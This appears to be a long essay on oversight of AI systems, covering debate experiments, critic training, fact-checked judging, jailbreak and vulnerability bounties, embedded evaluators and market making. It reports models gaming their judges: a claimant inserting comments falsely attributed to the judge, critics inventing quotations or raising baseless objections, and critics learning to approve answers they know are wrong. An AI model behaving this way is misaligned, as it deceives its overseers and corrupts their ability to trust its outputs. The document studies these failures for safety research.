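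Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or the judge too reluctant to change its mind. They did not examine these transcripts in detail, so either explanation could be right. The two rewards also measure different things, so the learning rates are hard to compare. But the result shows that a model able to recognise a wrong answer can still struggle to learn how to persuade a judge.

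Other judges are too easily persuaded. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts from their experiment on code and logic problems to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself. Claude Opus 4.5 always had, with or without a critic. The smaller gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% of cases when it heard only the proposer defending its answer, and in 31% when a critic took part.

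A judge that defers to the critic will accept true objections that it does not understand, but also false ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later write-up that added maths problems, reports the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly. For one pair of Qwen models, recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because questions that mislead the critic are probably harder. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of debate probably comes from the critic's better classification, which the judge merely approves.

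Deference to objectors raises p, the probability that the judge accepts an objection, for both honest corrections and baseless objections. A penalty for rejected objections then deters fewer baseless ones, because the judge rejects fewer of them.

### When a few fact checks help the dishonest side

Letting the judge check some facts might make it less dependent on the debaters. A researcher tested this in 2026 with debates about three fictional worlds, each described in about a page. The debates covered 106 questions, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description, then one argued for the correct answer and the other for an incorrect one. Each made three statements in each debate, and they debated every question three times.

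The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It read the debate but not the description of the world. Before ruling, it could ask a separate fact-checking model whether the description supported particular statements. The fact-checker, also a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

| Fact checks allowed | Dishonest side's wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side's wins, 8B judge |
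|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

With the 70B judge, the dishonest side was about five times as likely to win with two fact checks as with none. Each figure for up to five checks comes from 318 debates, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 checks, the dishonest side lost every debate, but there were only 39. If its true chance of winning were still 1.9%, as with no checks, it would lose 39 debates in a row about 47% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that 20 checks are better than none.

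The researcher looked at debates that the judge got right without checks but wrong with them. In about 60% of these cases, the 70B judge had checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest side, and the fact-checker had called it false. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but did not mention whether there was a dispute, so the fact-checker should have replied "not addressed". It replied "no" instead, which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

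In most of the remaining cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side. The fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge wrongly took this as support for the dishonest side's whole argument. About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors were of this kind.

The fact-checker's mistakes are a flaw in this experiment, and a better one would avoid many of them. Without any errors of that kind, and with nothing else changed, the dishonest side would have won about 4% to 5% of debates with two checks and the 70B judge, if the 60% figure holds for those debates. That is still at least twice its share without checks, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

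People also check statements that are true but irrelevant, so the problem is a general one. The theoretical protocols avoid this by fixing in advance which claim the judge will check and what follows from the result. A judge that chooses what to check must first work out which facts the dispute depends on, and it often needs the debaters' help to do that.

Without any checks, the 70B judge was right 98% of the time about worlds it knew nothing about, which is also a little suspicious. The false answers may have been easy to spot, or Llama may have defended them badly. Fact checks might have been more useful against a model that argued better for false answers.

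### Does debate improve judgement?

The best early evidence came from experiments with people. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 participants, most of them experienced competitive debaters. Two debaters read a short science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge saw only the short passages the debaters chose to show. For comparison, other judges took part in consultancy, where a single expert argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being wrong.

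Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, not a meaningful difference. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges. When it was the consultant, they chose the right answer 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one.

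Michael and colleagues also examined the roughly two dozen human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument that the judge missed. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before the debaters could answer each other's opening statements. Some debates had more than one of these problems.

Judges who were at least 95% confident in their verdict were right only 88% of the time. This is a problem for long arguments, because Barnes and Christiano found that a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

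*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk surveying this research, describes stronger results with language models. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the same pattern after training a model to debate, whereas earlier attempts at training had not produced a significant gain. The models again debated stories that the judge could not read.

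Debate can help in such experiments simply because the debaters show the judge evidence it would not otherwise see. *Empirical Progress on Debate* also mentions tests by Google DeepMind on science and general knowledge questions, where debate had no clear benefit. Elasky and colleagues therefore let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer. In the later write-up, debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subjects.

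However, some of that advantage came from how badly judges did in consultancy. When gpt-oss models worked on maths problems, the judge scored 0.746 in debate and 0.682 in consultancy, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A judge that saw only the proposed answer, with no argument, scored 0.750, so debate only undid the harm of hearing one side defend itself. With the larger Qwen models on code, the judge scored 0.833 in debate and 0.661 with the answer alone, so the critic did help there.

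Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. For the stronger models, a single critique did about as well as a full debate and uses less compute. This result applies to judging existing answers, and longer debates might still be useful during training.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* compares debate with three other ways of testing a weaker overseer against a stronger system. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time. When the stronger system's general ability was 400 points above the overseer's, the researchers estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate. The estimates were 13.5% for a game about finding a hidden traitor, 10.0% for detecting malicious code, and 9.4% for preventing an AI's escape in a simulation.

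On one set of questions, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not become more persuasive. This suggests that a designer can benefit from improving the judge without better liars cancelling the gain. But on another set, neither side's skill changed much with general ability. A success rate of about half is also far too low for a safeguard, and the estimated rate fell further as the overseen system grew stronger.

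### Training with a critic

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most of these experiments used models that had not been trained in debate. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to act as both a claimant, which solved maths problems, and a critic, which attacked the solutions. The model was in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no further training. The judge ruled eight times on each solution. If six rulings favoured the claimant, the claimant earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

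The researchers tested whether a critic would prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from its judge without doing the task well. In the comparison runs, which had no critic, the claimant learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or to a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the claimant's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

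| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. On tasks without known answers, developers can't measure when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training. The two-point improvement is less certain, since it comes from only three runs without a critic and four with one. The statistical analysis also treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates confidence in the result.

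These benefits required extra computation. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value. About half of each batch trained the claimant to solve problems, and the rest trained the critic. Training therefore took more steps to reach its best accuracy. Using separate models for the two roles might stop them from interfering with each other, but would double the memory needed.

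The critic also had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In early trials without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think critics trained with current models will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. The limit helps prevent this, but it leaves less room to explain a subtle error, so it can lower e for an honest critic.

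With a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the claimant had misread the problem. Letting the claimant reply made the judge more accurate, and the claimant became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge. Debate training can therefore improve the claimant even when its critic is often dishonest. In another 2026 experiment, on easier maths problems, the claimant's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

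### Would losing teach critics to stop objecting?

Just as arbitrageurs lose funding after a run of losses, a critic rewarded for winning might also learn during training to stop raising true objections if the judge keeps rejecting them. This is an inference from finance, not an experimental finding, and whether it holds depends on the critic's reward for staying silent.

In Kenton and colleagues' training, the critic got very little reward for conceding. Suppose the judge rejects a wrong solution 10% of the time when the critic concedes and 40% of the time when it objects. The critic's average reward is then 0.1 for conceding and 0.4 for objecting, so it should object even though it usually loses. Consistent with this, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

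Repeated losses are more likely to change what such a critic objects to. If the judge keeps rejecting a true but difficult objection and sometimes accepts a complaint about ambiguous wording, training will favour the complaint. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic learned to make such complaints, and also to point out steps the claimant had skipped. They don't report whether the complaints replaced better objections.

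Silence becomes attractive when a critic can agree with the claimant at no cost. Elasky and colleagues describe a reward scheme that they hope to test, in which neither side earns anything if they agree, unless both are wrong, in which case both lose. Suppose a successful objection earns 1, a rejected one costs 1, and the judge accepts 40% of true objections. Objecting to a wrong answer then earns

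0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2

on average. If nobody ever discovers the errors that both sides agreed on, agreeing earns zero, and the critic learns to approve answers that it can tell are wrong.

The penalty for shared mistakes is meant to prevent this, but it works only if someone discovers them. If the penalty is 1 and the chance of discovery is k, objecting is better when 2p − 1 > −k, or

p > (1 − k)/2.

With k = 0.3, the critic should object if p is above 0.35, so it would now object. But if the same judge has to find the mistakes without hearing any objection, k may be close to zero.

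The comparison with arbitrage is also weak because Shleifer and Vishny's investors see the results of a single fund and may mistake bad luck for incompetence, while training averages over many debates. One unlucky run should therefore have little effect. The danger comes from a judge that consistently rejects a certain kind of true objection.

Third, the critic may learn nothing. When Guan and Hou trained models in prover-estimator debate, the prover earned mostly negative rewards but its behaviour barely changed. This is weak evidence about critics, because the models were small, the rewards were noisy, and the prover was defending claims instead of attacking them.

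Researchers could test this directly using answers they know to be right or wrong and critics that can agree without penalty. They would overrule a fixed share of true objections, say 0%, 30% or 60%, and train a separate critic at each level. They would then measure how often each critic objected to wrong answers, how many of its objections were true, and how well it could still identify wrong answers when asked directly. If the inference is right, critics that lose more often will object less but still spot errors just as well. If they object just as often but less truthfully, losing has taught them to mislead the judge. Repeating the test with the same number of rejections, either bunched together or spread out, would show whether a run of losses has a separate effect.

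Designers can reduce the danger by basing part of the critic's reward on planted errors, as McAleese and colleagues did. A critic that correctly identifies a planted error can earn that part of the reward even if the judge would have rejected the objection. The usefulness of this training would still depend on how closely the planted errors resemble the ones that matter.

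## What bounty hunters spend, earn and risk

The designers of a debate can make an AI critic look for errors, but a bounty hunter looks only when the prize seems worth the effort. Most searches find nothing, often because there is nothing to find. Suppose a search costs c, has a probability q of finding a flaw that exists, and pays R if it succeeds. Write π for the hunter's estimate of the chance that a flaw exists. On average the search gains

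πqR − c,

so it is worthwhile only if

π > c/(qR).

This is the earlier break-even condition with p = πq and no penalty for failure. Suppose a search costs $2,000, perhaps for 20 hours of a specialist's time, and has a one in five chance of finding a flaw if one exists. With a prize of $25,000, the search breaks even when the chance that a flaw exists is 2,000/(0.2 × 25,000), or 40%. Hunters who put that chance at 30% will not search, even though a 30% chance might worry the system's users.

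Each failed search also makes a flaw seem less likely. Suppose a hunter starts out 80% sure that a flaw exists, and each search has an independent one-in-five chance of finding it if it does. After eight failures the estimate is just over 40%, so the hunter tries once more. After nine it is 35%, and the hunter gives up, having spent $18,000. The company sees only that nobody has claimed the prize. With a prize of $50,000, the hunter would give up after 13 failures, when the estimate would be 18%. In practice, people try their most promising ideas first, so q falls over time and they usually stop sooner.

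Competition weakens the incentive further if only the first hunter to report the flaw wins the bounty. The table's figures apply when several equally skilled hunters each search once, at the same time, and everyone who finds the flaw is equally likely to report it first.

| Hunters | Chance that at least one finds an existing flaw | Each hunter's chance of winning if a flaw exists | Chance of a flaw needed to make searching worthwhile |
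|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 49% | 16% | 49% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 59% |
| 10 | 89% | 9% | 90% |
| 12 | 93% | 8% | Over 100% |

If everyone puts the chance of a flaw at 60%, five hunters will take part but a sixth hunter will not. Twelve hunters would lose money on average even if they were certain a flaw existed.

### Why hunters stop before the last flaw

Financial markets have the same problem, since nobody would pay for research if prices already reflected its results. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that prices instead reflect only part of what informed traders know, which lets those traders earn enough to cover the cost of their research.

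In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, some traders pay for information about an asset's return, and the others try to infer that information from the price. Random changes in the asset's supply keep the price from fully revealing it. As more traders buy the information, the price reveals more of it and the advantage of buying it shrinks. The market settles when traders do equally well whether or not they buy it. Prices are then still partly wrong, which Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", and informed traders earn enough from the remaining error to cover the cost of their research.

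With a bounty, hunters stop searching when they put the chance of a flaw at c/(qR), which is 40% in the first example. A company that wants them to continue until the chance is 1% has to offer $1,000,000, but it pays only when a search succeeds. When a flaw is 1% likely, one search in 500 succeeds, so the average payout per search is $2,000, the same as the cost of the search. Rare flaws therefore require a large prize but not necessarily a large budget. Few individuals could afford to keep searching until they won, though, because they would spend an average of $1 million per prize.

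The comparison with trading is inexact because a bounty is usually a fixed sum. A trader's profit grows with the pricing error, so larger errors attract more research.

### Planting errors to keep people checking

Blockchains have a version of this problem called the verifier's dilemma. A blockchain is a record of transactions kept by many computers, which rely on one another to check each new entry. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* that these computers also compete for a reward for adding entries. A computer that skips the checking gets a head start, and it loses little as long as the others are honest. If a system pays checkers only for catching errors, effective checking can also deter cheating so well that they have nothing left to catch. They may then stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again.

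*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposes planting errors as a remedy. Its system, TrueBit, occasionally makes a participant submit a wrong answer on purpose and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it. Checkers don't know which answers are wrong, so they have a reason to check even when nobody is cheating.

Let f be the share of answers with a planted error, J the jackpot, q the chance that a check catches an error, and c the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile if fqJ > c, whatever the checker believes about real errors. If a check costs $1 and always catches an error, a $500 jackpot works as long as more than one answer in 500 contains a planted error. Just above that rate, the average payout is slightly more than $1 per answer, so the method costs no less than paying checkers a flat $1 per answer. Its advantage is that checkers cannot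 collect the money without doing the work.

Planted errors also help a company decide what to conclude when hunters find nothing. If hunters catch 60 of 100 planted flaws, q is about 0.6 for flaws of that kind. A company that put the chance of a similar real flaw at 10% could lower its estimate to about 4% if the same hunters found none. This inference fails if real flaws are harder to find than planted ones, or if hunters learn to recognise planted flaws and look only for those. The company must also remove every planted error before anyone relies on the answer.

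### What AI companies have offered

In its bounties for biological risks, OpenAI asks for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that works on a whole set of dangerous questions. It opened applications for one bounty in July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and followed it with another for GPT-5, for which testing began in September (OpenAI, 2025).

| Start of testing or applications | Questions to answer | Prize for a universal jailbreak | Other prizes |
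|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 for the first | $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten with several prompts; smaller discretionary awards |
| September 2025 | Ten biological and chemical questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 for the first | The same |
| April 2026 | Five biological questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 for the first | Smaller discretionary awards |
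| July 2026 | A predefined biological safety challenge | $50,000 | Smaller discretionary awards |

In the example above, doubling the prize from $25,000 to $50,000 halves the threshold to 20%. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement also does not limit the larger prize to the first success. If several hunters can win it, they no longer lose part of their expected reward to competitors.

OpenAI's rules for the April 2026 bounty place all prompts, model responses, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense because a working jailbreak could help someone do serious harm. But it also prevents hunters from building a public reputation through this work, and they may waste time on ideas that others have already tried. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a model with no reported jailbreak withstood 5,000 hours of searching or only 50.

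*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's tests of filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for one without success. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public as a game with eight levels. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four completed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The two versions differed, so the second group's success does not mean that the first group missed the same flaw.

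The public contest paid about $15 for each hour of work, and nearly all the participants received nothing. At $100 an hour, their time would have been worth almost seven times the prize money. Many presumably took part out of curiosity, for the challenge or for recognition, which the stopping rule doesn't include. A sponsor can get a lot of searching done cheaply this way, but it can't count on the same enthusiasm for a long, tedious investigation whose results must stay secret.

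### Lawsuits, account bans and rejected reports

AI companies' terms of service often forbid people to get around a model's safeguards, so a company could ban or sue a bounty hunter who meant only to report a flaw. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he used it to produce near-copies of film scenes.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for this testing. People with bad intentions might claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies either let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance or set up a fair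 appeals process for those they suspend.

A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a shared system for sending each report to all the developers it concerns. A jailbreak for one model often works on others, so a report to a single company may leave the rest exposed.

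Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI now has separate bounties for biological risks, other safety problems and security flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical vulnerabilities in its information systems but excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models, subject to its discretion. Someone who wants to try a jailbreak therefore cannot count on that policy for protection and has to look to the rules of a specific programme.

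The stopping rule gives a rough idea of how much these risks matter. Suppose a search carries a 10% chance of losing an account that the hunter values at $3,000. The average cost of searching rises from $2,000 to $2,300, and the threshold rises from 40% to 46%. If the company also rejects 30% of valid reports, as duplicates or for other reasons, the threshold rises to 2,300/(0.2 × 0.7 × 25,000), or 66%, even though the advertised prize is still $25,000.

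### Reports that arrive faster than people can check them

AI has made searching for flaws much cheaper, at least in software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites a benchmark called CyberGym, on which language models found under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Someone still has to triage the reports, deciding which are real and urgent, and then repair the flaws. In open-source projects, volunteer maintainers often do that work.

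Cheap reports can make a bounty unworkable. If an AI-written report costs $1 to produce and the prize is $500, submitting it is profitable on average whenever its chance of success is above 0.2%. If a maintainer needs three hours to check each report, and only one in 500 is real, the project spends 1,500 hours for every genuine flaw. A $50 deposit that the sender loses if the report is wrong would raise the break-even chance of success to 51/550, or about 9%. It would also put off honest beginners and people who cannot spare $50.

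Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its cash bounty in January 2026 because of a flood of poor reports. He wrote that more than 15% of submissions once described real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. If each report took three hours, the work behind each real vulnerability would have risen from at most 20 hours to more than 60.

The problem continued after the prize ended because AI companies now search for flaws without one. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives software companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself. Its reports are generally better than the early AI-written ones, but there are thousands of them. Openwall (2026), a software security website, preserves the totals Anthropic gave in May,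 and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws since patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. At the average pace over that period, patching the remaining flaws would take nearly four years. Maintainers will not patch all of them, since some are minor or turn out not to be flaws.

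A November review by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, was harsher. By then, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws, and its public ledger listed 7,349 of them. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) writes that Garrity counted 217 of the ledger's entries as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Anthropic had not yet reported 193 more. The rest were 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings Anthropic had withdrawn.

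KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the review with Anthropic's own figures and found that the 217 were only the entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic counts 629 flaws as patched because it includes any patch that appeared after its report, whether or not the maintainer replied. Someone else may also have reported some of these flaws, so the larger count does not show how many repairs happened because of Anthropic.

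Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November, while its models produced almost 12,000 more findings, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the wider count of patches rose by 208, from 421 in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) to 629. Repairs therefore continued, but far more slowly than discovery.

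Duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw. A bounty hunter in that position would do the work and earn nothing. This suggests that slow triage wastes searches as well as leaving flaws open.

Anthropic had human reviewers for only about 6,000 of the first 29,000 candidate flaws, and describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". In October 2026 it began offering maintainers reports that no person had reviewed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes this as an optional service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many cannot. By early October, Anthropic had sent almost 5,000 unreviewed reports to projects that asked for them.

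The service shifts the work of triage from Anthropic to the maintainers. Stenberg received 45 reports on curl and had published 34 of them by early November. Of those, he had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and not yet judged nine, so at most 44% were real. Anthropic's figure for correct findings is 94.2%, but KIberblick notes that it covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms examined. Duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix also count as correct. One project is too small a sample to show that the 94.2% is wrong, but it shows how much checking a maintainer may still have to do.

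Maintainers have responded by changing what they accept. Since 26 October 2026, curl has taken reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, where anyone can help. KIberblick, which runs its own vulnerability search, recommends that projects ask for a working demonstration with every report. It checked each of its 120 findings before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick's effort is much smaller, and the group has an interest in promoting its method, but its results suggest that careful checking before submission makes repairs more likely.

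A larger prize does little good once a project receives more reports than it can assess. If a project can assess 100 reports a month and receives 1,000, doubling the bounty lengthens the queue but doesn't lead to more repairs. The same money might do more if it paid people to check reports or write patches. AI companies can handle reports about their own models more easily than volunteer projects can, because they can rerun a reported jailbreak automatically. They still need experts to judge whether the resulting answers are dangerous, and time to strengthen the safeguards without blocking legitimate questions.

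### Assessors who work inside the company

Companies can also give outside assessors a fixed period of access to look for problems. The assessors get a salary whether or not they find a flaw, so the stopping rule no longer applies. They can also investigate questions that are hard to define in a bounty, such as whether a company's training methods encourage deception.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, had begun working with access similar to an employee's. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them freely. METR's first report from inside the company estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, including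 about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

That is roughly 1,100 hours of work, worth $110,000 at $100 an hour. A one in five chance of OpenAI's $50,000 prize is worth $10,000 on average, so no hunter would take on such a project for it. METR also reached an answer that nobody could submit to a bounty. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

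OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ between assessors.

| Assessor | Company | People and time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic cannot block a report but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; statements by employees need its formal confirmation or independent evidence |
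| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers whether models try to undermine their own safeguards and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

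Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings, including anything missing from the public version, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. People with authority over OpenAI could therefore learn of a serious problem with an unreleased model without the public knowing.

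Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Von Arx considers such conversations important because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

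Even when access is wide, the public may not see the evidence. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are but cannot check the reasoning behind them.

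Anthropic announced in October that it could require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. According to METR, Anthropic had a broader right for this report and could require redaction of any non-public information. Almost everything an assessor learns inside a company is non-public, so the scope of that right may matter more than the promise not to block publication.

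An assessor with a secure salary may also have a reason to hold back. A critical report could lead the company to refuse access next time, much as a bounty hunter might lose an account. Embedded assessors have more to lose, because they may have spent months negotiating access, while a hunter can turn to another company's bounty. There is no direct evidence that this risk has softened any of their reports. The right to disclose refusals and redactions makes retaliation more visible, but it does not oblige a company to grant access again.

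Payment could add to this pressure. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. Refusing payment removes one source of dependence, but someone else has to pay the staff. Anthropic is taking a different approach with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation still has no settled funding system.

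## Why markets may underpay for corrective information

If assessors are salaried, someone has to decide in advance how much checking to pay for. A market could avoid that decision by paying for each piece of information according to how far it moves a price or changes a buyer's mind. But a true correction may change the buyer's mind less than the misleading claim it corrects, and the buyer may not be able to tell which was worth more.

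### How market making works

The two models in *AI safety via market making* are a market maker, which predicts a person's final belief, and a trader, which writes text to shift that prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the training goes as follows:

1. The market maker states the probability that the person will end up answering yes.
2. The trader writes whatever text will move that probability furthest, in either direction.
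3. The market maker reads the text and predicts again, and the trader earns the size of the change.
4. The two models repeat this until the prediction stops changing.
5. The person reads everything the trader wrote and gives a final probability. The closer each of the market maker's predictions was to this figure, the better it scores.

The developers then discard the trader and keep the market maker. If training has worked, its answer is what the person would believe after hearing every argument that could change their mind.

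Suppose the market maker starts at 0.4. A misleading argument would raise the person's belief to 0.8, and a rebuttal would bring it back to 0.4. Early in training, the market maker follows each argument, so the trader earns 0.4 for misleading the person and another 0.4 for the rebuttal. A well-trained market maker predicts the rebuttal and stays at 0.4, so neither the misleading argument nor the rebuttal earns anything. The lack of reward for the rebuttal is the same problem Grossman and Stiglitz identified.

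A prediction can be stable without being correct. One reader of the proposal pointed out that the trader could write something that persuades the person to stop reading, after which nothing would change their mind. Another asked what would happen if someone had posed the question "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" to a person in 1690. People have argued about that question for more than three centuries without settling it. Hubinger replied that he could not say how a market maker trained on questions that are settled more quickly would handle one that takes so long.

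### Why the trader must not save information for later

Hubinger's proposal resembles an older one by Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar", which rewards a liar for information that changes your mind. Paul Christiano decided it would not work, because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into tiny pieces and collect a reward for each.

Suppose a buyer wants to know how many of ten coins landed heads, and pays for the size of each change in their estimate. The estimate starts at five, and each coin they see moves it up or down by half a coin. A seller earns 5 in total by revealing the coins one at a time, but only about 1.2 on average by revealing all ten at once, because the buyer then pays only for the difference between the true number and five.

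Hubinger's solution is to make the trader myopic, so that it cares only about its reward for the current step. A myopic trader reveals all the information that points in one direction in a single message. If six coins landed heads, it first reveals the six heads, which raises the estimate from 5 to 8, and then the four tails, which lowers it to 6. It still earns 5, but the buyer learns everything in two rounds instead of ten. After the first round, however, the estimate is further from the truth than it was at the start. Myopia prevents the trader from delaying information, but the buyer still needs the next round to learn what the trader left out of the first message.

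A reader also used an example with coins to argue that the trader might withhold information even if it considered only one step at a time. Suppose there are far more coins than rounds. If the market maker always gives the true number immediately, the trader earns nothing. The trader does better by sometimes revealing a random coin and sometimes staying silent, because the market maker then cannot predict the person's final estimate exactly.

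Hubinger replied that a trader reasoning this way is not myopic in his sense, because it considers how its own habits shaped the market maker's predictions. He wants a trader that treats those predictions as fixed. He suggested using a training method that does not reward planning across steps and inspecting the models for signs of such planning, but said it was still unknown whether this would work. The reader guessed that market making would not converge on the truth even with unlimited training, but thought self-play debate could be proven to reach its equilibrium because it is a zero-sum game. Guan and Hou's later experiments with prover-estimator debate, however, did not reach the intended equilibrium.

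### What the judge has to work out alone

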